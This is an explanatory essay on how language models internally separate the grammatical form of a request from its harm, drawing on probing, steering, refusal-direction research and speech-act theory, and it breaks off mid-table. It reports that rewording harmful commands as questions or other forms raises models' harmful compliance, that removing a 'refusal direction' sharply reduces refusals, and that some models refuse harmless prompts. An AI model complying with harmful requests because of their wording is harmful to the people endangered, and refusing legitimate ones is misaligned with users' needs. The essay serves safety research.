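# How language models represent the form of a request and the harm in it

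## The question, and how a model's internal states are read

Large language models are programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A refusal is usually easy to recognise because it tends to open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but finding out which property of the request caused it is much harder.

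Every request has a form and a content. "Describe the daily routine of a honeybee", "What is the daily routine of a honeybee?" and "I would like to know the daily routine of a honeybee" all ask for the same information, but the first is a command, the second a question and the third a statement. Linguists call this a difference in grammatical mood (imperative, interrogative or declarative). The content can also change while the form stays the same. "Describe the daily routine of my neighbour" is still a command, but it asks for something a stalker might want, and a careful assistant might hesitate. Philosophers of language draw a related distinction between the force of an utterance and its propositional content.

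Only the content can make a request harmful. It doesn't follow that a model's refusals depend on content alone, since the examples that teach a model to refuse come in particular wordings, and the model may pick up the wording along with the harm. Crossing two forms with two kinds of content gives a table on which to test this:

| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Command** | "Describe the daily routine of a honeybee." | A command with a harmful object |
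| **Question** | "What is the daily routine of a honeybee?" | A question about the same harmful object |

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in only one feature. In the table, adjacent prompts in a column differ only in form, while those in a row differ in what they ask for.

### Four possible arrangements

A model could handle the table in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What the model represents internally | What it refuses |
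|---|---|---|
| Harm-only refusal | Form and harm, separately; refusal depends on harm | Harmful commands and harmful questions equally often |
| Joint refusal | Form and harm, separately; refusal depends on both | Harmful commands more often than harmful questions |
| Mixed signal | A single quantity that rises with harm and also with command form | Harmful commands most often; harmful questions no more often than some harmless commands |
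| No harm signal | Form and vocabulary, but not harm | Harmful and harmless prompts alike, once their vocabulary is equally alarming |

Counting refusals narrows the possible explanations. If a model refuses harmful questions as reliably as harmful commands and answers the harmless prompts, harm-only refusal is the natural explanation. If it answers more of the harmful questions than the harmful commands, the counts can't distinguish joint refusal from a mixed signal, because both can produce the same pattern of answers. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one case of joint refusal as a "soft AND-gate", in which harm and command form each contribute to the decision to varying degrees.

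How to repair the model depends on which of those two arrangements it has. Under joint refusal, the model already represents the question as harmful, and training only has to link refusal to that information. A model with a mixed signal would first have to learn a distinction it lacks. Telling the two arrangements apart requires examining the model's internal states.

### Hidden states and directions

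Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update to each list and adds it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Researchers often use the hidden state of the last token, because it can draw on all the tokens before it.

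Suppose instead that a hidden state had only two numbers, and that the four cells of the table came out like this:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Command** | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| **Question** | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

In this toy model, changing a request from harmless to harmful adds 2 to the first number, whatever its form, and changing it from a question to a command adds 2 to the second, whatever its content. Harm therefore lies along the direction (2, 0) and command form along (0, 2), so the two are kept separate.

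Nobody hands researchers the directions in a real model, so they estimate them. The simplest method is the difference in means:

direction = mean hidden state of group A − mean hidden state of group B

The two harmful prompts average (3, 2) and the two harmless ones average (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the harm direction, (2, 0). Form cancels out because each group has one command and one question. If the harmful group had contained only commands and the harmless group only questions, the result would have been (3, 3) − (1, 1) = (2, 2), which mixes harm and form equally.

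Cosine similarity measures how far off such an estimate is. It is the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The similarity between (2, 2) and the true harm direction is 0.71. With thousands of numbers per hidden state, two random directions nearly always score close to 0, so 0.71 would look like a fairly good match even though the estimate reflects grammar as much as harm. A smaller imbalance between the prompt sets causes a smaller error. If 90% of the harmful prompts and 60% of the harmless ones were commands, the estimate would be (2, 0.6) and the similarity would be 0.96.

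In real hidden states, each group of prompts forms a cloud instead of a point. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts, so directions seldom line up with individual numbers. Not every concept has a direction. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

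A probe is another way to find a direction. It is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. The version that Poulis and colleagues used subtracts the average hidden state, multiplies what is left by a list of weights, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · (h − mean))

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, and σ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. With weights (1, 0) and the overall mean (2, 2), both harmful prompts in the toy table score +1 and both harmless ones −1, which σ turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The weights are themselves a direction, so a difference in means can serve as a probe too. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that difference-in-means probes trained on true and false statements worked as well on new data as other probes did. The directions they identified also had more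 influence on the model's output.

Training a probe on commands and testing it on questions can distinguish joint refusal from a mixed signal. In the toy table, a harm probe passes this test because the first number means the same thing in both rows. If the model kept only the sum of the two numbers, harmless commands would be at 4 and harmful commands at 6, so a probe trained on commands would draw its line at 5. Harmful questions would also be at 4, so the probe would call them harmless. No probe could separate harmful questions from harmless commands using the sum alone, because both have the same value.

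Mixed signals can also reverse a probe's answers. The best-studied case concerns truth and negation, where truth corresponds to content and the word "not" to form. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored almost perfectly on affirmative statements but near 0 on negated ones, where they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both.

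*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and computes one truth direction from the affirmative pair and another from the negated pair. Their sum gives the part of truth that negation leaves unchanged, and their difference gives the part that negation reverses. For requests, the same method subtracts harmless from harmful, first among the commands and then among the questions. In the toy table both results are (2, 0), so their difference is zero and harm is independent of form. If the questions had given (−2, 0), the sum would have been zero and there would be no general harm direction.

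In the truth experiments, the balance shifted with depth. At layer 7, the part that flips accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and the general part for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for roughly a third, and in later layers the general part accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal*, had found that true and false statements separate in a two-dimensional subspace at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues regard that as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth. A model could likewise mix form and harm in early layers and separate them in later ones, and a researcher who looked at only one layer would see only one of these arrangements.

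### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a property is recoverable from the hidden states. It doesn't show that the model uses that property, because the probe is a different classifier from the model it examines (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

A probe may detect a feature that is only correlated with the property it was trained to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports probes that beat chance at detecting a concept absent from the hidden states. They did so by using a correlated feature, and their accuracy rose with the correlation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise finds high accuracy in probes that rely heavily on spurious cues. A "harm" probe trained to separate harmful commands from harmless questions could score perfectly by detecting commands.

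A probe can also find information that is present in the hidden states but doesn't affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states that represented the objects, but swapping those states for others did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them. So a weak probe result doesn't show that a hidden state has no influence on the answer.

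Settling the matter takes an intervention: change the hidden state, let the model carry on from there, and watch the output. The usual intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state or subtracts it:

new state = old state + α × direction

where α sets the strength. In the toy table, take the harmful question at (3, 1) and add the command direction (0, 2), which moves it to (3, 3). Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2. It was refusing the question already, and nothing changes. Suppose instead that it refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 5. The total rises from 4 to 6 and an answer turns into a refusal. Steering has separated harm-only refusal from joint refusal, which a probe could not have done, since the hidden states are identical in the two cases.

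Barez and colleagues warn that steering with a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, and that it can disturb several features at once. Finding no effect after removing a direction is also weak evidence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A change in behaviour after steering is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, especially when a push of similar size in a random direction does much less, but it doesn't show how the rest of the mechanism works.

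Unlike probes and differences in means, sparse autoencoders don't require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and keeps the number of features in use low by also penalising their total activity. If the model had learned such features, the honeybee command might become the sum of a command feature, an insect feature and a handful of others. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and proposing a rough description. Barez and colleagues also list failures of the method, including features that almost never activate, near-duplicates, and dictionaries that differ when training starts from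 a different random seed.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used such features to measure the gap between the information present in a model's internal states and the information the model uses. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and they took an existing truth probe for that model. They then ranked 16,384 features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features did shift the probe's readings considerably,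 as expected if the probe reads information that the model mostly doesn't use.

This is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them. A probe can show that a model represents form and harm separately, but finding out which one refusal depends on requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

### The refusal direction

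Researchers were already steering refusal in 2023, when Panickssery and colleagues found a direction that changed refusals in multiple-choice tests but not in longer replies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal more broadly in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at every layer, at the tokens between the instruction and the model's reply. For each combination of layer and token, they subtracted the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then used a second, smaller set of prompts to choose the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect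 on anything else. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only make the model output the first word of an apology.

Then they added the chosen direction to the hidden states while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answered these instructions refused them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.

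The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, but what it represents is less clear. The yoga reply not only declines but calls the activity dangerous, as one might expect if the push had made yoga register as harmful. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", and in their earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they make no claim about its meaning. Their prompts could not settle the question because harm and refusal largely coincided in them. The models refused most of the harmful prompts and answered most of the harmless ones, and the team filtered the exceptions out of the validation and test sets. Other researchers, some of them earlier, have looked for a harmfulness direction separate from refusal. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only representation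 of it, or a complete one.

Arditi and colleagues drew their 128 harmful instructions at random from three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and took the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The appendix to their paper describes no matching of the two sets by topic, length or grammar, although they call the prompts "contrastive pairs" and Barez and colleagues describe the harmless ones as "matched".

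The appendix prints five random examples from each set, and in each case four are commands and one looks like a question. Ten prompts out of 256 is weak evidence, but it suggests that commands were about equally common in both sets. In the toy table, equal shares of commands are enough to make form cancel out. The refusal direction therefore probably doesn't just separate commands from other prompts, though differences in topic, length or the style of the source collections could still have affected it.

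If those examples are typical, most of the prompts on both sides were commands. The direction then mainly describes the difference between harmful and harmless commands, the top row of the two-by-two table. We can't tell from averages dominated by commands whether a harmful question would land in the same place as a harmful command or well short of it.

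## What speech-act theory says about force and content

A minimal pair of a harmful command and a harmful question is harder to write than it sounds, because rewording a request can also change what the speaker is doing with the words or what they want done. Philosophers have distinguished between these changes since the 1950s in speech-act theory, which treats speaking as a kind of action.

### Saying something and doing something

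If your manager tells you, "You'll be more punctual in the future," you may understand every word and still wonder whether it is a prediction, an order or a threat. The sentence is an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*. The three readings differ in illocutionary force, a term from J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) founded the field.

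Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker may perform at once, as when a manager tells an employee to be on time. Saying a meaningful sentence is a locutionary act. Ordering the employee to be on time, in saying it, is an illocutionary act. Getting the employee to buy an alarm clock, by saying it, is a perlocutionary act.

The words "I promise to read that novel" have the force of a promise only if the speaker is serious and the situation is suitable. Someone who mumbles them in their sleep hasn't promised anything. This example counts against L. J. Cohen's 1964 objection that force adds nothing to meaning because the meaning of the words already makes them a promise.

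Austin's locutionary acts, as Reiland (2024) explains in *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts*, include saying that something is so, asking a question and telling someone to do something. What is said is therefore more than a bare content, and a question and a command already differ at this level. Kissine, in *Sentences, utterances, and speech acts*, quotes a Dashiell Hammett detective story in which a character separates saying from asking: "I didn't say it. I asked it." John Searle objected that if asking and telling already have force, and all force is illocutionary, then locutionary acts are just illocutionary acts.

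### A force applied to a content

Searle's alternative was to take the proposition out and treat everything else as force. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), writes a speech act as F(p), where p is the propositional content and F the force that the speaker gives it. The Stanford entry illustrates the idea with three sentences about a door:

- "Is the door shut?" = ask(the door is shut)
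- "Shut the door!" = command(the door is shut)
- "The door is shut." = assert(the door is shut)

F isn't a scale that runs from weak to strong. Searle lists at least twelve ways in which speech acts differ and builds his classification mainly on three: the point of the act, the state of mind it expresses, and its "direction of fit". He explains direction of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. Both end up with the same list, but if the man comes home with pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct the mistake with a pencil and the shopper can't. The detective's words have to fit the world, whereas the shopper has to make the world fit the words. Searle arrives at five classes:

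| Class | Point | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | Commit the speaker to something's being true | Words to world | Belief | "The hive is quiet." |
| Directives | Try to get the hearer to do something | World to words | Desire | "Describe the hive." |
| Commissives | Commit the speaker to doing something | World to words | Intention | "I'll check the hive." |
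| Expressives | Express an attitude to something the speaker takes for granted | None | Varies | "Thanks for checking the hive." |
| Declarations | Make something so by saying it | Both | None | "You're fired." |

The content of a directive is always that the hearer does some future act. Searle counts questions as directives too, because someone who asks a question is trying to get the hearer to answer, which is itself a speech act. The command and the question about the honeybee therefore have the same illocutionary point, although they differ in grammatical mood.

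This doesn't quite fit the sentences about the door. The question and the command share the content that the door is shut, but one speaker wants an answer and the other wants someone to shut the door. An experimenter who matched prompts this way would change the task along with the grammar, so Searle's "the hearer does A" is the better content to hold constant when testing a chatbot.

Searle also gave four conditions for a successful request. A course handout, *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), reproduces them from his 1975 work on indirect speech acts. In the table, S is the speaker and H the hearer, and the last column shows how speakers can make a request by bringing up one of its conditions.

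| Condition | For a request that H do A | A request that brings it up |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | H is able to do A | "Can you pass the salt?" |
| Sincerity | S wants H to do A | "I'd like you to pass the salt." |
| Propositional content | S predicates a future act A of H | "Will you pass the salt?" |
| Essential | The utterance counts as an attempt to get H to do A | None needed: this is what makes it a request |

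### How mood and force come apart

"Can you pass the salt?" is an interrogative sentence that speakers mostly use to make a request, so Searle called it an indirect speech act. On his account, the hearer infers the request by considering why the speaker would ask. The speaker surely knows that the hearer can reach the salt, so has little reason to ask a plain question about it. But a request to pass the salt requires that the hearer be able to pass it, so the speaker is probably raising that ability because they want the salt.

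Not everyone agrees that this takes reasoning, or even that there are two acts. Rod Bertolet holds that the speaker only asks a question, which happens to show what they want. According to an overview by Harris, Fogal and Moss, also called *Speech Acts*, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone hold that the sentence's conventional meaning contains a question followed by a request. A language model could infer the request from "Can you" or treat the words as a fixed phrase, and experiments on how models interpret indirect requests bear on which it does.

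*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) applies Searle's categories to messages people send to ChatGPT. Nearly all the sampled messages were directives, but their grammar varied. A user who wants a translation can write "Translate the song", "I ask you to translate the song", "I need this song translated", "Can you translate this song?" or just "translate song". Some users paste in only the lyrics.

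A sentence's grammatical mood can differ from its force in other ways too. "Who needs another meeting?" is grammatically a question, but a speaker who says it with a sigh is usually asserting that nobody does. Force also depends on the speaker's rank relative to the listener's. In Searle's example, a general who asks a private to clean up the room has probably given an order, while a private who asks the general has made a request or a suggestion.

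A speaker can also say or write a command without issuing it, for example by quoting it. Someone who writes 'Translate "Describe the daily routine of a honeybee" into French' has issued one command, to translate. They have mentioned the other command without using it, and a chatbot that replied with facts about bees would have misunderstood. The Stanford entry's example is "I intend to shut the door", which contains the words "shut the door", but it is less clear because "shut" is an infinitive there and only looks like an imperative.

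Statements work the same way. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that someone can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone, without asserting it. Donald Davidson argued in 1979 that no special word or punctuation mark could guarantee that a speaker means what they say, because actors and jokers would immediately start using it too.

So what the opening table called "form" covers three things, and an experiment should vary them separately:

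| What changes | What stays the same | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Force and the act requested | "Translate this song." / "Can you translate this song?" |
| Force | Wording, and therefore mood | "Can you translate Welsh?" from someone comparing chatbots / from someone with a Welsh letter to read |
| Use or mention | The wording of one sentence | "Describe the daily routine of a honeybee." / 'Translate "Describe the daily routine of a honeybee" into French.' |

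The last pair is not quite minimal, because the user wants a description in one and a translation in the other. A cleaner test compares two translation requests, one with a quoted command and one with a quoted question. The user orders a translation both times, and only the mood of the quoted sentence differs. If a supposed "command direction" in a model's hidden states is stronger for the quoted command, it responds at least partly to the grammar of the quoted sentence, whether or not anyone is giving that order.

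### Whether content can be free of force

F(p) assumes that p can be the same thing whether someone asserts it, asks about it or orders it. The best-known argument for a content without force comes from Gottlob Frege, and Peter Geach revived it in 1965. Take this inference:

- If the hive is quiet, the bees are asleep.
- The hive is quiet.
- Therefore, the bees are asleep.

Someone who says "If the hive is quiet, the bees are asleep" does not assert that the hive is quiet. If they then add "The hive is quiet", they do assert it, and it follows that the bees are asleep. This inference is valid only if "the hive is quiet" means the same thing in both sentences, so asserting can't be part of what the words mean and must come from somewhere else. Stokke (2016), in a review of *Propositional Content*, quotes Geach's remark that a proposition can be "now asserted, now unasserted, and yet be recognizably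 the same proposition".

Frege's logical notation separates a content from the judgement that the content is true, using a different stroke for each. Only contents combine into larger contents, and each sentence has at most one judgement stroke.

R. M. Hare extended the idea to commands in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He rewrote "You are going to shut the door" as "Your shutting the door in the immediate future, yes", and "Shut the door" as the same sentence with "please" in place of "yes". He called the shared phrase the phrastic, and the "yes" or "please" the neustic. In 1970 he split the neustic in two, using "tropic" for the sign of mood and keeping "neustic" for the sign that the speaker subscribes to what they are saying. In these terms, a quoted command has a tropic but no neustic.

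Ordinary speech offers some evidence that statements and questions can share a content. If Ann says that Fido will fetch his stick and Bob asks whether Fido will fetch his stick, Ann can reply, "That's what I just said." Harris and colleagues add that it is notably harder to find similar evidence that commands share their contents with statements or questions. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for applying F(p) to requests.

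The distinction between force and content faces other difficulties. "Who loves the funk?" doesn't have a single proposition as its content, and semanticists now usually treat the content of such a question as a set of possible answers. Several treat the content of a command as a property or an action. Sentences such as "Mow the lawn and I'll wash the car" are also hard to express in Frege's notation, because one half is a command and the other isn't. Harris and colleagues think a modified distinction may still work, in which force determines which part of the hearer's mind or of the conversation an utterance changes, and content determines what it contributes there.

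Peter Hanks goes further. In *Propositional Content* (2015) he separates two claims that people run together. The "taxonomic" claim is that statements, questions and commands all share the same contents. The "constitutive" claim is that there is nothing assertive about a proposition in itself. He rejects both. In his notation, the contents of "Clinton is eloquent", "Is Clinton eloquent?" and "Clinton, be eloquent!" are:

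- ⊢⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩
- ?⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩
- !⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩

The parts are the same each time, but the signs in front stand for predicating, asking and ordering, which are different acts of combining them. Hanks holds that these acts turn a list of parts into a proposition.

Hanks argues against neutral content in the abstract of *Varieties of cancellation*, a paper for the Collège de France, on the grounds that nothing can be true or false unless it takes a stand on how things are, and that asserting and judging consist in taking such a stand. His book makes the argument with an example of error. Someone who represents Clinton as eloquent is mistaken if Clinton isn't. A person who took no position couldn't be mistaken, so representing Clinton as eloquent can't be neutral. *The content of force*, another Collège de France paper, argues similarly that people can carry out a command,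 or fail to, only if it takes a position on what to do.

Hanks uses "cancellation" to explain why someone who says "If the hive is quiet" doesn't assert that it is quiet. The speaker does predicate quietness of the hive, but in a context that removes the usual commitment, as a stage does for an actor's lines. He adds that Frege needs something similar. Frege thought that assertion was built into the form of declarative sentences, so he also has to explain why someone who utters a conditional doesn't assert its clauses.

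Stokke doubts that cancellation eliminates neutral content. Hanks adds a sign to the actor's utterance, writing it as ~⊢, and writes the sincere speaker's as ⊢. But one could just as well write the sincere speaker's as +⊢ and say that assertion needs a context of its own. The act common to both would then be neutral again. Hanks replies that nothing an actor does on stage, however sincere, can turn the lines into real assertions. Stokke accepts this but doesn't see how it decides which utterance needs the extra sign. He also notes that the book never discusses indirect requests, though Hanks's view rules out one account of them, on which a person who says "Can you reach the salt?" makes a request without asking a question.

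Mitchell Green argues that we need some neutral act of combination in any case, for instance to suppose something in order to refute it. Thomas Hodgson objects that asking whether Frank the goose honks combines Frank with honking without committing anyone to his honking. If the combination in a question can be neutral, Hanks can't call the idea of a neutral act incoherent. *Committal Question* defends Hanks by arguing that asking is a committal act too. Indrek Reiland has tried to keep predication committal without cancellation, but Ghalbi, in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, argues that Reiland's theory needs cancellation to account for acts that represent something without commitment.

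Soames (2023), in *New Thinking About Propositions Response to Hanks and Buchanan*, defends neutral predication with an example from vision. On his account, brain events count as predicating redness because light from red objects reliably causes them. Commitment comes with the perceptual belief that contains the predication.

I think the objections show that neutral content is at least coherent, which is enough for Geach's argument, but they don't show that statements, questions and commands all share it.

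### What each side would lead one to expect in a model

These philosophers were writing about language, but we can ask what a model would look like if it stored requests the way each theory analyses them. If it separated force from content, as in F(p), we might expect hidden states like those in the toy table, where a harm probe trained on commands also works on questions.

Hanks's view suggests that the parts of a content carry over from one mood to another but their combination doesn't. A probe for the topic of neighbours might therefore work on both commands and questions, while a probe for who does what to whom might work only on the mood it was trained on. This matters for harm because the same words can make very different requests, such as protecting a neighbour from a stalker and protecting a stalker from a neighbour.

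The two sides also lead to different expectations about quoted commands. If force is something a speaker adds, one might expect the signal for a command to be missing when the user only quotes one. If quotation cancels force, the signal should be present, along with something that blocks its usual effect. Stokke's objection becomes a practical problem here, because the difference in means between issued and quoted commands can't show whether issuing a command adds something or quoting it takes something away.

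Even a clear result wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute. Harris and colleagues explain that for Austin and Searle, force and content belong to different levels of abstraction at which we can describe a speech act. Two acts can have the same content when described this way, even if a network computes them in unrelated ways. And if a network did reuse one representation across statements, questions and commands, Hanks could say that the representation captures what the three kinds of act have in common.

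We also can't use these theories to predict what we will find in a network. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that the standard accounts assume explicit rules and discrete symbols, and rely on human-specific assumptions that suit predictive systems poorly. Soames's causal account looks easier to apply, but it might not distinguish a direction for harm from one for alarming vocabulary. Under this account, one could say that a direction represents harm if harmful requests reliably activate it, and such requests might reliably activate both directions.

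### Where the harm lies

If the content of a request is that the hearer does A, the harm lies in A and in what someone is likely to do with the result, not simply in the proposition or the topic. A question about when armies first used poison gas and a request for instructions to make it are about the same thing, but the question can be answered with a date, while the instructions would give someone the means to make a weapon.

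The act can also stay the same while its likely use changes. A carer and a stalker might ask for a description of a neighbour's daily routine in identical words. The fact that the neighbour leaves home at eight is harmless to give to the carer but dangerous to give to the stalker. A model has to estimate the use from the request and whatever context it has.

Mentioning words instead of using them doesn't make them safe either. Someone who asks for a translation of dangerous instructions hasn't ordered anyone to follow them, but the translation could be as usable as the original. A request to translate a threatening letter could come from a police officer or from the person who intends to send it.

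Rewording a request can accidentally change the harm in it. "Write a speech against the new road" asks for a finished speech, while "What are the arguments against the new road?" asks for a list, so the two differ in more than form. If a harmful pair differed in the same way, a model that refused the command and answered the question might be responding correctly to the lesser harm in the question. "Translate this song" and "Can you translate this song?" are a fairer pair because a helpful reply to either is the same translation.

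## What changes when only the wording of a request changes

A model may treat a question differently from a command simply because it hasn't recognised the question as a request. "Can you translate this song?" is easy to recognise because people often ask chatbots such things. Hints are harder, and a model that misses one will answer the literal question or comment on the statement. So before comparing refusals across wordings, we need to know how well models recognise indirect requests.

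### Recognising an indirect request

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests this by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation in which someone asks it. In one item, a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model has to pick what the guest is implying from five comments. The right one is "Please close the window." The wrong ones include an offer to turn on the heater and a plain wish to know whether the host is cold, which the same question could convey in other situations.

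GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote most of the 300 questions and all the situations, and crowd workers checked the results. Arai and Ren kept 819 items on which at least four of five workers agreed, and chose 400 hard ones as the benchmark. People answered 88% of the hard items correctly, and guessing would score 20%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the twelve models, at 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%.

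The gap is probably smaller than it looks. People had largely agreed on every item, so human accuracy could hardly fall far below 80%. The hard subset is also weighted towards items on which the workers disagreed with a model. On the full set GPT-4o scored 82%, though it had also written the items. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Many of the errors came from models reading too much into a question. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The scores pool requests with offers, insults and complaints, so they don't show how often models miss requests.

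An earlier test in Korean does separate them. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 items in pairs, and each pair puts the same statement in two situations. For example, a husband who says "It's nice outside" when his wife asks about the weather is informing her, while a wife who says it to a husband who has been lying on the sofa all weekend is suggesting that they go out. The model chooses from four kinds of speech act, one of which would fit the other situation.

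Claude 3 Opus, the best of twelve models from 2023 and 2024, scored 72% overall, while 52 Korean adults scored 78%. Statements meant as directives were the hardest kind for people and for nearly every model. People recognised 72% of them, Claude 3 Opus 63% and Mistral Large 38%. The paper lists the same three scores for GPT-4 as for a small Mistral model. These scores don't average to GPT-4's total for indirect speech acts, so GPT-4's row is probably a copying error.

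Some of the items are disputable. In one, a restaurant employee tells customers queuing outside, "It's sold out", and the answer key calls this a suggestion to eat elsewhere. All 52 people and all twelve models took it as information, which suggests that the key is wrong. When a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the people and ten of the models recognised a request.

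Models do miss hints, but this can't explain why a model would comply with a harmful request in one wording after refusing it in another. A model that mistook the request for idle talk wouldn't supply the material the user wanted, so a model that does supply it has recognised that the user was asking for it.

### One request in eight grammatical forms

The largest test of how wording affects refusal is the behavioural part of *Mood Matters*. Klerings and colleagues started from JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all written as commands. They had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each prompt in seven other forms, which vary the mood, the tense and the voice (active or passive), and in one case turn the verb into a noun. This expands the two-by-two table from the start of this report to eight rows, one for each form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion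 had earlier found that changing only the tense of a harmful request can change a model's response.

The team tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two sizes from each of eight families. They gave each model every harmful prompt ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. WildGuard, a model trained to classify such exchanges, labelled the replies, and a prompt counted as answered if at least one of the ten replies was both compliant and harmful. The team also labelled 120 replies by hand, and 110 of their labels matched WildGuard's. In nine of the ten mismatches, WildGuard had labelled a compliant reply as a refusal, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

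Every model answered more of the harmful prompts in at least one other form than as commands. In the form that raised this number most, the increase ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since the larger model showed the larger increase in three of the eight families. The same form was worst for all 16 models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, even though taking the highest of seven results can make chance variation look like an effect.

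If the rewordings ask for the same thing as the commands, refusal can't depend only on harm in any of these models. The paper then looks for the cause with probes, steering and a training run.

Wording also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Klerings and colleagues counted these refusals for Gemma-2 2B, a Google model smaller than the 16 in the main test:

| Form | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Similar harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
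|---|---|---|
| Command | 100 | 25 |
| Statement | 98 | 30 |
| Each of the other six forms | 76 to 90 | 8 to 17 |

Commands and statements brought the most refusals from Gemma, for harmful and legitimate requests alike. A developer who looked only at harmful prompts would consider these forms the safest and miss the legitimate users Gemma turned away.

For each form, the first column minus the second roughly measures how well Gemma distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The difference was 75 points for commands and between 66 and 82 for the other forms. With only 100 prompts in each cell, that spread may be due to chance. The wording seems mainly to have changed how readily Gemma refused, with little effect on how well it distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

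Gemma's refusals don't fit the toy version of a mixed signal, in which command form counted for as much as harm and harmful questions were indistinguishable from harmless commands. Gemma refused at least 76% of the harmful prompts in every form and at most 30% of the harmless ones in any form. These results could still fit joint refusal or a mixed signal in which harm counted for much more than form.

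Nor does a command make a model refuse by itself. As a control, Klerings and colleagues gave three of the larger models 60 everyday commands from a collection called No Robots. The table shows the average share of ten attempts that each model refused, with every prompt in command form:

| Model | Harmful | Harmless but similar to harmful | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 99% | 35% | 0% |
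| Apertus 8B | 94% | 20% | 1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The form of a request seems to matter only when something else in it already looks harmful.

### How far to trust the increase

Counting a success in any of ten tries magnifies small rates. If a model answers a harmful prompt with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one answer = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

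| Chance on one try | Chance in ten tries |
|---|---|
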